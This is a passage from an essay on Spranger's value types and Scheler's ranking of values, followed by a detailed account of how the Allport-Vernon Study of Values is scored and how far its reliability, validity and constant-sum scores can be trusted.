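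The fourth premise doesn't imply that the middle four domains have equal worth. The political type wants power for its own sake, but people can want something for its own sake even if it isn't worth having. A critic could accept all of Spranger's definitions and still rank power lowest.

Hinrichs and colleagues read Spranger as holding that the regions of culture differ in kind but are equal in worth, so that a politician's form of life is no better than anyone else's. This seems to contradict ranking the religious domain first. Both can hold if the equality applies to kinds of work and talent, while the religious value is the meaning a person finds in life as a whole. A baker and a bishop would then do equally worthy work, and either might reach or miss the highest value. That reading fits Spranger's broad use of "religious", but it is an interpretation by sympathetic editors.

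If the domains are equal and people can reach the highest value through any of them, the general order of values doesn't determine which one a particular person should take. That depends on her gifts and circumstances, and Spranger discusses this individual choice in his chapter on the personal ideal. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, his views on schooling were similar: he wanted children to discover and develop their main gifts. The editors conclude that education should offer different kinds of routes, with room to rise within each, instead of one ladder with the university at the top. Someone's ideal could still be wrong for her, for instance if she became a scholar to please her father, but not merely because it differed from her neighbour's.

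### Scheler's order for everyone

Max Scheler ranked values in four levels, rising from the pleasant through the vital and the spiritual to the holy, and claimed that this order holds for every person at every time, whether or not anybody notices it. His account of morality depends on the order, because he defined a good will as one that realises the higher value and an evil will as one that realises a lower value at the expense of a higher one.

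Scheler says we discover the order of values in acts of preferring, which are a kind of feeling and not a calculation. He lists five marks of a higher value: it lasts longer, people can share it without dividing it, it depends less on other values, it satisfies more deeply, and it is less relative to the kind of creature that feels it. For example, two people who share a loaf get half each, but two people looking at a painting can both enjoy all of it.

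When Scheler treats duration as a mark of a higher value, he means a duration that belongs to the value itself, not to the object that has it. A granite kerb does not have a higher value than an act of kindness just because it lasts longer. It makes no sense to tell someone "I love you until Thursday", though one can sensibly plan to enjoy a bath for an hour. But understood this way, the marks rely on much the same sense of which values are higher that they were supposed to support.

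Spranger's six domains only partly match Scheler's four levels. The religious domain corresponds to the holy. Knowledge and beauty are both on the spiritual level, so the levels alone do not rank the theoretical domain against the aesthetic. Usefulness has no level of its own, and Scheler treats it as serving the pleasant, which would put the economic domain near the bottom. Power has something in common with vital strength but isn't the same. Love is even harder to place, because for Scheler it is the movement of the mind that reveals higher values. A researcher grading Spranger's domains by Scheler's order would therefore have to guess where the political and social domains belong.

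Scheler also ranks pure types of person, with the saint first, followed by the genius, the hero, the leading mind of a civilisation and the artist of enjoyment. Spranger does not rank his types this way. Scheler did not expect everybody to live like a saint, however, because he thought that a person may recognise an objective good that she alone is called to pursue.

### People who disagree about the order

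The main objection to ranking the domains by worth is that people who disagree about the order have no shared standard for settling it. Suppose two people argue about whether truth ranks above beauty. If one appeals to what we can prove, he has already favoured truth, just as the other favours beauty if she appeals to what makes life splendid. They could look for a standard outside both domains, but they would have to defend that standard too, and the argument would start again.

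The sociologist Max Weber gave this objection its best-known form. He compared the regions of value to warring gods, and held that people can use science to work out what follows from serving one of them, but not to decide which to serve. Flitner (1998), in *Vom Kampf der Professoren zum „Kampf der Götter“*, argues that one of Weber's central texts on this, the "Zwischenbetrachtung" ("Intermediate Reflection"), grew out of a dispute with Spranger. Weber first published it in 1915, so he can have known only Spranger's early essay and not the full book. In it, he describes a religion of brotherly love in conflict with the economy, politics, art, sexual love and science, which is close to Spranger's list. Weber expected the conflict between the domains to continue, whereas Spranger hoped to bring them together in one person.

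Spranger knew this objection well. In the 1961 essay he complains that if scholars take value-freedom so far that they exclude even reflection on values, they can still calculate the consequences of a standpoint but can no longer discuss its worth. His complaint fairly describes what such a university would lose, but it doesn't show that the discussion would ever reach a result.

One of Spranger's better replies is that we always judge from some place in history, and that admitting this is different from relativism, the view that no standpoint is better than another. In a 1929 work he says that we find ourselves in the middle of the relative and have to begin there, and he describes historical reflection as a way to gain at least a piece of something timeless. The encyclopedia entry *Spranger, (Franz Ernst) Eduard (1882–1963)* explains the theory behind this. Spranger added a third, normative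 dimension to the individual mind and the shared culture, and this dimension guides history through art, religion and philosophy. It is a relativized form of Hegel's absolute spirit, so presumably nobody should expect to possess all of it.

His other reply follows from his psychology. If everyone has all six tendencies, the two people arguing about truth and beauty each have some experience of what the other cares about, and each may discover that she had undervalued it. People do sometimes change their minds this way, which is hard to explain on Weber's picture of warring gods. But two people may understand each other's values perfectly and still disagree about which ranks higher.

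At that point Spranger relies on conscience, but people's consciences differ too. Roeßler reports that Spranger kept returning to the question of how to educate conscience in a world of divided faiths and worldviews. He demanded that scholars in the humanities keep testing themselves for the effects of their nation, class and temperament. This should remove some errors, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two people who have both tested themselves honestly.

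Scheler can answer that disagreement about values no more disproves their order than colour-blindness disproves the difference between red and green. In his view, love helps people see higher values, hatred prevents this, and resentment may lead people to disparage what they cannot have. Some people surely do misjudge values for these reasons. But the comparison with colour is weak, because we can test for colour-blindness in ways that the colour-blind person accepts, such as asking him to sort cards that other people sort reliably. Nobody has a similar test to settle whether an atheist is blind to the holy or a believer is imagining it.

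So the objection leaves Scheler's order unproved but not refuted, and people can still argue about parts of it. The objection is a more serious problem for anyone who treats the order as established and grades other people by it.

### Two opposite rankings

Ingrid runs a small retreat house and ranks the six domains as religious, social, aesthetic, theoretical, political, economic. Tomasz sells boiler parts and ranks them in the reverse order, so they disagree about all fifteen pairs of domains.

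If the evidence for the rankings is good, we can say that Ingrid would probably give up income for prayer and Tomasz probably would not. We cannot infer that she is kinder or more honest than he is. She might neglect her mother for the retreat house, and he might drive across the county on Christmas Eve to bring a valve to someone whose heating has failed. If he sells a cracked valve as sound, we can condemn that without ranking any domains.

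We can call Ingrid's ranking better than Tomasz's only if some domains are worth more than others. Spranger's definitions seem to put the religious domain highest and the economic domain lowest, as Ingrid does, while Tomasz does the reverse. But Tomasz may have put the religious domain last because he dislikes church. If building up a sound business gives meaning to everything else he does, then he has found religious value, in Spranger's wide sense, in trade, and his ranking misdescribes him. He may also have put the economic domain first because he has two children and a large debt. In that case he is responding to what is urgent, and he might agree with Ingrid about what is highest.

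If neither explanation applies and Tomasz really does think that nothing matters more than profit, someone who accepts Scheler's order can say that he is mistaken about worth. They should add that this verdict depends on Scheler's order, so that readers know what they would have to dispute. The verdict would apply only to his ranking, not to his whole character. A researcher can't avoid judging by calling the two rankings equally good, because that is also a moral claim and needs a defence just as much as Scheler's does.

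## Scoring the Study of Values and reading the scores

The Study of Values produces rankings like Ingrid's and Tomasz's from 45 questions about ordinary preferences. According to Camille (1945), *Une présentation et une étude critique du questionnaire A-V-S*, a thesis on the test and its French translation, Allport and Vernon used only two of Spranger's ideas to write the questions: that we know people best through their values, and that values come in six kinds.

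Scoring needs nothing beyond simple arithmetic. Reading the scores is harder, because the six of them add up to the same total for everybody.

### The questions and their points

Part I has 30 questions with two answers each, and respondents divide three points between the answers. They give 3 and 0 if they clearly prefer one answer, or 2 and 1 if they slightly prefer it. In one question, which Sidanius reproduces, respondents choose between being a banker and being a politician, assuming they have the necessary ability. Points for the banker count towards the economic domain, and points for the politician count towards the political domain.

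Part II has 15 questions with four answers each. The respondent gives 4 to the answer she likes best, then 3, 2 and 1. For example, one question has four answers for what someone with influence over a city's schools could do: promote music and art (aesthetic), encourage the study of social problems (social), provide more laboratories (theoretical), or make the courses more practical (economic). This question has no answer for the political or religious domain.

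Part I distributes 90 points (30 questions × 3 points) and Part II distributes 150 (15 questions × 10 points), for a total of 240, or an average of 40 for each of the six domains. Each domain has 20 of the 120 answers, 10 in each part. The lowest possible score in a domain is 10, because each of its 10 answers in Part II earns at least one point, and the highest is 70.

Allport and Vernon tried to make each question's competing answers about equally attractive, and Camille says they threw out several questions that failed this test. They also varied the wording and mixed up the domains so that respondents could not easily work out the scoring key and answer as the person they would like to be.

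They then checked each answer against the rest of the questionnaire. For each domain, they compared the quarter of respondents who scored highest on it with the quarter who scored lowest. They kept an answer only if the gap between the two groups was more than three times its probable error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it. One question in the 1931 edition had men choose between a wife who could win social prestige, one who liked keeping house, one with a spiritual outlook and one with artistic gifts. (Women answered another version.) The gap for the prestige answer, which counts as political, was 3.09 times its probable error, just enough to keep it, while the gap for the spiritual answer was 6.36 times its probable error. This procedure selects answers that agree with the other answers for the same domain, but it does not establish that a man who wants a wife with social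 prestige also wants power.

### How the design balances the domains

The 1931 design compares every domain with every other equally often within each part, so that no domain scores high just because it was compared mostly with unpopular ones. In Part I each pair of domains appears twice, the second time in reverse order. For instance, question 1 puts the theoretical answer before the economic one, and question 16 puts the economic answer first.

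Each domain appears in ten of the fifteen questions in Part II, alongside three other domains each time. That makes thirty comparisons, six with each of the other five domains. Beauty and power, for example, each appear in ten questions and appear together in six, so 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 questions contain at least one of them, and exactly one question leaves out both. The same is true of all fifteen possible pairs, so each question leaves out a different pair, and every possible set of four domains occurs exactly once.

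Because of this balance, we can calculate the scores of a perfectly consistent person. Someone who always preferred the domains in the same order, and always gave 3 and 0 in Part I, would score 70, 58, 46, 34, 22 and 10. Allport and Vernon used the same evenly spaced pattern as a standard of consistency, on the slightly different scale of their first edition. Someone who answered at random would score near the average in every domain. Someone who thought hard about each question and cared about all six domains equally would too, so the totals can't distinguish the two.

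### Scoring Marta

Marta's answers from the evening of the volcano class show how the points add up. Ten questions in Part I pair a theoretical answer with an answer from another domain, with two questions for each of the other five domains. Each pair of questions is worth six points. Marta gives the theoretical answers 4 points against the economic domain, 4 against the aesthetic, 4 against the social, 5 against the political and 3 against the religious, for a total of 20. In Part II she ranks the theoretical answer first twice, second six times and third twice, which gives (2 × 4) + (6 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 30 points. Her theoretical score is therefore 50. The other five scores are calculated the same way.

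| Domain | Part I | Part II | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 20 | 30 | 50 | 1 |
| Social | 19 | 29 | 48 | 2 |
| Religious | 15 | 26 | 41 | 3 |
| Aesthetic | 14 | 24 | 38 | 4 |
| Economic | 13 | 22 | 35 | 5 |
| Political | 9 | 19 | 28 | 6 |
| All six | 90 | 150 | 240 | |

Her top ranking depends on very few answers. In both of the Part I questions that set knowledge against helping, she gave knowledge 2 points and helping 1. If she had reversed one of those answers, the theoretical and social domains would have tied at 49, and if she had reversed both, the social domain would have ranked first. Her political score is twenty points below her social score, and no single answer could change that order.

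Checking the column totals reveals mistakes in addition but not an answer entered under the wrong domain, because the points still add up to 90 or 150. Camille found this mistake easy to make on the original score sheet, because the first answer to a question did not always belong in the left-hand column. Copying and adding took about eight minutes per person. If somebody left a question blank, the scorer divided its points equally among the answers, giving each 1½ in Part I and a rank of 2½ in Part II, so that the total stayed the same.

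### Correction figures

Despite the effort to make the answers equally attractive, some domains scored higher than others with almost everybody. Allport and Vernon adjusted the scores from Part II to compensate.

In the 1931 edition respondents ranked the answers in Part II the other way round, with 1 for the favourite, so a low sum meant a strong preference. The scorer turned the sums over by subtracting them from a fixed number. Without any correction this number would have been 40 for every domain. Allport and Vernon instead used 39 for the theoretical domain, 41 for the economic, 41 for the aesthetic, 36 for the social, 41 for the political and 42 for the religious. The whole test then came to 180 points, an average of 30 per domain. (Giving the favourite 4 points adds ten to every domain and produces the later average of 40.)

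Camille works through the answers of a respondent called F.L. The fourth column below shows the scores F.L. would have had without the correction.

| Domain | Part I | Part II, sum of ranks | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 11 | 29 | 22 | 21 |
| Economic | 7 | 31 | 16 | 17 |
| Aesthetic | 16 | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Social | 14 | 22 | 32 | 28 |
| Political | 21 | 20 | 41 | 42 |
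| Religious | 21 | 23 | 38 | 40 |

F.L.'s own answers put the social domain third and the aesthetic fourth, but the correction reverses their order. The figure of 36 lowers everybody's social score by four points because the social answers were popular in the group on which Allport and Vernon based their figures. A corrected score therefore reflects how strongly F.L. favoured a domain compared with that group, as well as with the other five domains.

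There is a good statistical reason for doing this. In *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, the psychologist Clemans (1966) studied constant-sum, or ipsative, scores, which add up to the same total for everyone. He recommends using them to rank one person's traits only if the traits have equal averages in the reference group, or after subtracting those averages. He adds that the underlying traits should also have equal spread, but nobody can check this from the scores, and no later adjustment can correct for unequal spread.

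But people may have chosen the social answers more often because they sounded nice, or because most people do care more about other people than about power. The correction is the same in either case, so if the second explanation is right, it removes a real difference in values. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore say whether the scores are corrected. The correction figures above are for the 1931 questions, and a scorer using a later edition needs that edition's figures. Each set of figures must add up to zero to keep the total at 240.

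### The editions, and three renamed domains

Allport and Vernon revised the questionnaire with the psychologist Gardner Lindzey in 1951, and the three published a third edition, *A study of values* (1960). According to a catalogue entry, that edition was meant to measure the "relative prominence" of six interests or motives.

The main substantive change in 1951 was to the social domain, which had been a problem from the start. Doig (1951), in *A Logical … Allport-Vernon Study of Values*, recounts that Allport and Vernon compared the scores of 48 people with ratings of them and found clear agreement in every domain except the social one. Two years later, Allport and Hadley Cantril reviewed the existing research and conceded that nobody had found evidence for a social attitude as broad as Spranger's. Camille partly blames Spranger for defining the domain's limits rather vaguely.

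The revised edition narrowed the social domain to altruism and philanthropy. Spranger's social type could include someone who gave all their love to one person or to their family, but such a person may get a low social score on the revised edition if they have no particular interest in good causes. The narrower domain is easier to measure, but social scores from 1931 and 1960 don't measure quite the same thing.

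Some of the old questions were outdated by the time Kopelman and colleagues constructed the fourth edition in 2003. The 1931 question about wives assumed a male reader, so women needed a separate version. Another asked whether to regard the Bible as beautiful mythology or spiritual revelation, which a Hindu or a Muslim might find hard to answer either way. If two editions ask different questions, a difference in scores between students who took one in 1960 and students who took the other in 2010 could come partly from the change in questions.

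*Values Survey*, one of the shorter adaptations, is a teaching version with six four-answer questions and a warning not to take the results too seriously. Respondents give 1 to their favourite answer, as in 1931, so scoring it by the later rule, which gives 4 to the favourite, would reverse every ranking.

Companies that sell value profiles have renamed three of the domains. *6 Attitudes of Spranger (Values)*, a set of training slides, keeps the old names for the theoretical, aesthetic and social attitudes but calls the economic attitude "utilitarian", the political "individualistic" and the religious "traditional". The matches are clear because the slides describe the utilitarian person as wanting an adequate return on every investment of time, talent and resources, the individualistic person as wanting the highest position and the greatest power, and the traditional person as pursuing the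 highest meaning in life.

"Utilitarian" is arguably an improvement on "economic", because Spranger defined the economic attitude by usefulness. The other two names, "individualistic" and "traditional", are misleading. A hermit is individualistic in the everyday sense but has no power over anyone. The slides connect the traditional attitude with following a "book" or system, which fits an orthodox believer much better than an immanent mystic such as Goethe.

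### What a constant total does

Suppose Marta takes up painting and comes to love it, while still caring as much as ever about her patients, her rocks and everything else. If she answers the questionnaire again, her aesthetic score will rise, and the other five must fall by the same total. A reader who compared the two sets of scores might conclude that she had lost interest in her patients.

For the same reason, no person or group can score higher than another in all six domains, or even higher in one and equal in the rest. A group's six average scores add up to 240 if every member has answered every question, so adding them up is an easy way to check a published table.

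The constant total also affects correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two scores rise and fall together. Since the six scores have a fixed sum, the sum has no variance, or spread. But the variance of a sum is made up of the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them, and six scores have six variances and thirty covariances, counting each of the fifteen pairs twice. If every domain has the same variance *v*, and *r* is the average correlation, then

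6*v* + 30*rv* = 0, so *r* = −6/30 = −0.20.

When six scores have a constant sum and equal spread, the correlations between them average −0.20 in any group, whatever its members value. Clemans proves the stronger result that, under this condition, each domain's correlations with the other five also average −0.20.

Real scores do not have exactly equal spread, but their average correlation is close to this figure. Sidanius reports the fifteen correlations that the 1960 manual gives for 100 women, and they average about −0.18. The lowest, −0.48, is between the theoretical and religious domains. A good part of it would be there even if the two domains were unrelated, so it should not simply be read as a conflict between science and faith. The positive correlation of 0.27 between the social and religious domains is more interesting, because the scoring pushes correlations below zero. Sidanius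 thinks that this and the few other positive correlations would be even larger without the scoring effect. That may be so, but Clemans warns against inferring even the sign of an underlying correlation from constant-sum scores.

The scores are least reliable for comparing people. Suppose we could directly measure how much someone cares about each domain, from 0 to 10, and the questionnaire registered only how far each domain lies above or below that person's own average. A domain at the average scores 40, and each step above it adds four points. Omar, a placid man who quite likes nice things, could then outscore Lena, who is passionate about nearly everything, in a domain she cares about more than he does.

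| | Theoretical | Economic | Aesthetic | Social | Political | Religious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena cares | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 54 |
| Omar cares | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Lena scores | 44 | 36 | 36 | 44 | 36 | 44 | 240 |
| Omar scores | 40 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 240 |

Lena cares about beauty twice as much as Omar does but scores twelve points lower on it. Both scores are correct as measures of each person's own priorities, since beauty comes first for Omar and ties for last for Lena. But if we needed someone to save a threatened church with fine windows, we should ask Lena, because the scores don't compare how much two people care about beauty.

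Allport and Vernon warned users about this from the beginning. In their 1931 manual, which Clemans quotes, they pointed out that the highest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the lowest value of someone in whom all six are strong.

Clemans invented ten students with four measurements each, one of which was identical for all ten, and adjusted every student's scores to the same total. The measurement that had been identical then varied more than any of the others. So a class could show a wide spread of religious scores even if all its members cared equally about religion, because they differed in how much they cared about everything else. This is unlikely, but a reader cannot rule it out from the scores alone.

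The six scores always total 240, so once we know five of them, the sixth adds no information for prediction. Clemans imagines a researcher who selects candidates for the ministry and finds that the religious score predicts success best. The researcher could delete that score and predict just as well from the other five, as long as he chose new weights for them. This works because a low total for the other five means a high religious score.

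### Forced choice or absolute scores

Having people rate each domain separately, say from 1 to 7, could avoid this, because a score could then rise in one domain without falling in another. Psychologists have good reasons not to always use separate ratings.

Real decisions require giving something up. Marta has to skip her class to sit with a patient, but on a rating scale she could give 7 to both knowledge and helping, which wouldn't show which matters more to her. Some people also agree with almost any statement that sounds respectable, and all six domains can sound respectable. A forced-choice format makes them choose between domains, so they can't agree with everything. Clemans spent most of his monograph on the drawbacks of constant-sum scores, but he acknowledges evidence that forced choice is less prone to socially acceptable answers and harder to fake.

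Forced choice also distorts the scores. Someone equally bored by banking and politics must still distribute three points between them, and those points count the same as the points of someone who badly wants to be a banker.

The main argument for absolute scores is that they contain more information. Anyone who has them can turn them into constant-sum scores by subtracting each person's average, but nobody can simply reverse the calculation. Clemans measured the loss with six ability tests taken by 129 students at the University of Washington. Together, the tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' later grades, and at 0.47 after he removed the differences in overall level. This loss is easy to understand, since a student who is good at everything will probably get good grades. It is less clear how much a values questionnaire loses by leaving out a person's general enthusiasm. The omission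 matters very little for ranking one person's domains, because subtracting the same amount from all six scores doesn't change their order.

In practice, ratings may measure traits much less well than the absolute scores that the mathematics assumes. Clemans describes a study in which R. D. Talbott compared a forced-choice personality test with rating scales designed to measure the same traits directly. The forced-choice test predicted eight of ten outcomes better than the ratings did. Clemans says the ratings were not very good measures of the traits, so the result doesn't refute the mathematics.

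In *The Measurement of Values*, Pack (1973) reports a related problem. He gave five values questionnaires to 208 college students in Vancouver, after rewriting three of them so that the scores within each depended less on one another. Scores for seemingly the same value in different questionnaires had less in common than scores for different values in the same questionnaire. Differences in the questionnaires' content may fully explain this, but one would also expect it if some students habitually mark high and others low, and the habit affects scores differently in each format.

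Researchers who use ratings often try to remove such habits by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. The resulting scores again have a constant sum, which brings back the problems described above, but the researchers still have the original ratings and can analyse the data both ways. Forced choice is well suited to finding out which value comes first for Marta. To find out whether Marta cares more about beauty than her sister does, researchers need absolute scores and some reason to believe that the two women use the rating scale in the same way.

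### Recovering absolute scores from choices

Statisticians have since developed models that partly get around the constant total. The best known are named after L. L. Thurstone, an American psychologist who in the 1920s described a person choosing between two answers as picking whichever appeals more at that moment. The strength of each answer's appeal varies somewhat from one occasion to the next.

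The modern versions use a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each domain. They assume that an answer's appeal depends on how much the person cares about its domain, how attractive the answer is to everyone, and chance. Each answer also has a weight for how strongly its appeal depends on the person's concern for the domain. A ranking of four answers is treated as six pairwise comparisons, and a 3–0 split in Part I counts as a bigger difference than a 2–1 split. A computer then searches for the weights and each person's six levels of concern that make the recorded answers most probable.

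A person's overall level of concern can affect their choices because the answers have different weights. Suppose the pull of an answer about beauty is twice the person's concern for beauty, while the pull of its rival is the person's concern for truth plus 5. Someone whose concern for each is 3 feels pulls of 6 and 8, and chooses truth. Someone whose concern for each is 8 feels pulls of 16 and 13, and chooses beauty. Each person cares about the two domains equally, but they answer differently because the second cares more about both. If the two answers had equal weights, raising both concerns by the same amount would raise both pulls equally and leave the choice unchanged.

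The method depends on having answers with clearly different weights, and enough respondents to estimate those weights. It works best when some answers count against a domain. In the Study of Values every answer counts in favour of one, so the model has little evidence of whether somebody cares a lot about everything or not much about anything. The method also needs the answers to the separate questions. A researcher who has only Marta's six totals cannot use it, because two people with different answers and different levels of concern can have the same totals.

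## Checking that the questionnaire measures six values

Marta's theoretical score of 50 is useful only if she would score about the same next month and if her answers reflect how much she wants to know things. Psychologists call a test reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers intended. A bathroom scale used to test height would be reliable but not valid, because its readings would be consistent but would measure weight.

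### Reliability

The quickest check takes one sitting. Researchers split the answers for each domain into two halves, score each half and correlate the scores. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they then estimate the full test's reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at .82, for example, the estimate is .90. The slower check is to give people the same questionnaire twice.

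Sidanius reports the manual's figures for the 1951 edition:

| Domain | Split-half | Retest after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | .84 | .87 |
| Economic | .93 | .92 |
| Aesthetic | .89 | .90 |
| Social | .90 | .77 |
| Political | .87 | .90 |
| Religious | .95 | .91 |

These are high figures for a questionnaire about values. In 1957 another 53 people took the test twice, two months apart, and the average correlation was .88. Cantril and Allport had conceded in 1933 that the questionnaire's worst feature was the low reliability of its social scores. Narrowing the social domain to altruism in 1951 seems to have made the answers to its questions agree with one another, though social scores still changed more than the others over a month.

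The manual also reports that every answer correlated significantly with the total for its own domain among 780 students at six colleges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 780 people even a correlation of .1 is significant, and each total includes the answer itself, which raises the correlation.

Even a score with a reliability of .90 contains a fair amount of chance error. Suppose scores in each domain have a standard deviation of 8 points. The typical chance error in a score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), or 3.2 points for the theoretical domain and 2.5 for the social. For the gap between the two scores, it is √(3.2² + 2.5²), or about 4 points. Marta's theoretical score is only 2 points above her social score, so the order of her top two domains could easily change if she answered again on another evening. Her social score is 20 points above her political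 score, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce.

Each of these figures applies to a particular edition of the questionnaire. In 1936 John Rothney gave a revised version to 306 high-school boys, and its reliabilities ranged from .60 for the religious domain to .00 for the social domain. Anyone who shortens or rewords the questionnaire has to check its reliability again.

### What people meant by their answers

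Allport and Vernon checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing the scores of 48 people with ratings of them. Each rating averaged six judgements, five by other people and one by the person being rated. The scores and ratings clearly agreed except in the social domain, and Allport and Vernon suspected that the raters had been confused about what "social" meant. Including the self-rating weakens the check a little, because a person's mistaken view of himself could affect both his score and his rating.

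Doig (1951) thought that such evidence did not justify Allport and Vernon's claim to measure a single person's values. He cited an experiment in which Philip Eisenberg gave Brooklyn students 25 questions from a test of neurotic tendencies and asked what each question had meant to them. Every question separated high scorers from low scorers, the same criterion Allport and Vernon had used to choose the answers in their questionnaire. Yet no question meant the same thing to all the students, and some answered yes for the same reason that others answered no.

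Doig gave the 1931 edition of the test to thirty people with graduate or professional training and then interviewed them about their reasons. For each answer, he wrote down the motive it was presumably meant to reflect. He called a person's answer valid if the reason came reasonably close to that motive, invalid if it did not, and indeterminate if he could not tell. The results for nine answers show how much validity varied.

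| Answer | Intended domain | Valid | Invalid | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science should aim at truth | Theoretical | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Science should aim at practical uses | Economic | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Would rather teach economics than law | Economic | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Would rather teach law than economics | Political | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Would collect sculptures and paintings | Aesthetic | 8 | 1 | 0 |
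| Would spend a holiday among fine scenery | Aesthetic | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Would found a mental hygiene clinic | Social | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Would like to be a clergyman | Religious | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sees *The Last Supper* as expressing the highest spiritual emotions | Religious | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The reasons people gave for their answers are more informative than the counts. Five people wanted to teach economics because they cared about society, so they earned economic points for a social motive. Most of those who chose the scenery wanted to get out of the city and rest. Another question combined the claim that man is aggressive with the claim that abolishing war is therefore an illusion. Rejecting the combined statement earned religious points, but four of the people who rejected it agreed that man is aggressive and thought that war could end anyway.

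One question asked respondents how much Florence Nightingale, Napoleon, Henry Ford and Charles Darwin attracted them. They gave 100 explanations, of which Doig judged 51 valid, 20 invalid and 29 indeterminate. The explanations for Darwin had the best result, with 15 valid and only 1 invalid. Several people admired Nightingale for her willpower and five admired Ford for overcoming obstacles, but both reasons are closer to the political domain.

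These counts depend on one interviewer, who both set the standard for each answer and decided who had met it. He admitted that he was inexperienced, and the many indeterminate answers may be due more to his interviewing than to the questionnaire. The sample was also small and highly educated. Still, the observation that people go to the country for a rest doesn't need a second judge to confirm it.

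Each domain has twenty answers, so one person's odd reasons for choosing them will partly cancel out. But if nearly everybody picks the scenery because they are tired, their aesthetic scores all go up. That hardly affects who scores higher than whom, but it pushes the aesthetic domain up in each person's ranking.

The religious questions may measure conventional religion rather than religious value in Spranger's sense. Allport and Vernon admitted that it was hard to find activities in a Western culture that show religious value in this sense, and that listening to sermons is not purely religious. They kept such questions because the answers were consistent. Doig quotes the vocational psychologist Donald Super, who thought that many high religious scores reflected only "verbal conformity with the forms of religion". If Super was right, the domain's high reliability means that the questionnaire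 measures conventional religion consistently. An immanent mystic who never goes to church could easily score low.

### Three factors, or four, or six

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would roughly reproduce the correlations among a larger number of scores. Scores that rise and fall together are at the same end of a factor, while scores that move in opposite directions are at opposite ends.

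A constant total distorts the factor analysis, because every point given to one domain is taken from the others. The factors therefore tend to be contrasts, such as beauty against usefulness. Six scores with a fixed sum also cannot yield more than five dimensions, whatever people's values are.

Sidanius reviews four studies of how many dimensions the six domains contain.

| Study | People | Scores | Main factors |
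|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie, 1930s | 203 Chicago students | Absolute, from a new test of 144 items | Social; "philistine" (usefulness and power, at the expense of beauty); theoretical; religious |
| Duffy and Crissy, 1940 | 108 first-year students at Sarah Lawrence College | Constant-sum | Philistine; social; theoretical |
| Ferguson and colleagues, 1941 | 93 male undergraduates | Constant-sum, analysed with a test of vocational interests | Aesthetic and theoretical against economic; theoretical against political; religious and social against aesthetic; political against economic |
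| Sciortino, 1970 | 102 men and 48 women | Constant-sum | Aesthetic against economic; social against theoretical; religious and social against political |

None of the four studies found Spranger's six values, and they didn't agree on an alternative. Some of the disagreement comes from their methods. Lurie let his factors correlate, whereas the others required them to be independent. Sidanius considers that requirement a mistake because real dimensions are seldom independent. Lurie also found three minor factors, one of them aesthetic. Sciortino combined men and women, although the manual's correlations for the two sexes differ a good deal. For instance, aesthetic and social scores correlate at −.10 among the men and −.40 among the women.

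An analysis of six totals also cannot show whether the twenty answers behind each total measure the same value. Hubert Brogden examined this in 1952 by analysing the individual questions, and he found more than six factors, most of them narrower than a domain. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on whether researchers analyse totals or individual questions.

The most persistent result is that the economic and political domains merge. In the manual's sample of 100 men their scores correlate at .27, although the constant total pushes the average correlation down to about −.20. One reason for this is religion. Men with high religious scores tended to have low economic scores (−.43) and low political scores (−.42), so the points they gave to religion came largely out of both. Among men with the same religious score, the correlation would be about

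(.27 − .43 × .42) / √((1 − .43²)(1 − .42²)) = .11.

That is much lower than .27, but the other five scores still have a constant total, which alone would make their correlations average −.25 if their spread were equal. Something besides the scoring must connect the two domains. Lurie's result supports this, because usefulness and power merged even though his scores had no constant total.

The economic and political domains are connected partly because business offers both money and power. A student who hopes to run a company may want both without having asked herself which she wants more. Spranger thought that wealth gives the economic type power over people. The questions probably contribute too. If people choose Henry Ford because he beat his rivals, their economic scores will partly reflect political values.

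Allport, Vernon and Lindzey replied that the correlations were too small to show that there are fewer than six basic types. Sidanius reasonably finds this reply peculiar, since they had just explained that their scoring lowers the correlations.

A better defence is that a factor describes which values tend to occur together in a group of people, while Spranger's domains distinguish aims. Tall people tend to be heavy, so a factor analysis of body measurements might put height and weight on one factor called size. We would still need both words to describe a short, heavy man. In the same way, most ambitious people may want both money and power, but we need separate domains to describe a shopkeeper who is content with a steady profit and a head chef who earns a modest wage and terrorizes his staff. Ferguson's study of 93 men supports this distinction, because one of its factors had the political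 domain at one end and the economic at the other.

This supports treating usefulness and power as different aims, but it doesn't show that twenty short answers about each are enough to distinguish them. Doig's interviews give some reason to doubt that they are, so a small difference between a person's economic and political scores shouldn't carry much weight.

### Grades and a choice between two patients

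If the scores measure values, they should predict what people do outside the questionnaire. Grades are a convenient but imperfect test, since students can work hard for reasons unrelated to a love of truth. Among 150 students at Dartmouth College, Cantril and Allport found a correlation of .25 between grades and scores for the theoretical value, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in grades.

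Duffy and Crissy used all the scores together to predict teachers' ratings of their 108 students. The predictions had a correlation of .34 with the ratings, compared with .29 for an intelligence test, and the correlation was still .28 after they controlled for intelligence. But they chose the weights that fitted these students best, so the .34 would probably have been lower among new students. Chance alone should give a correlation of about .2 when five scores are freely weighted to fit 108 people. Rothney's correlations with school marks ranged only from −.13 to .24, which is not surprising given how unreliable his version of the questionnaire was.

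A high score does not mean that someone knows much about the domain. In a 1970 study of business executives, Gable found no relation between their economic scores and their results on a test of economic understanding. If anything, this supports the questionnaire, because Spranger's economic type wants useful results and need not know any economics.

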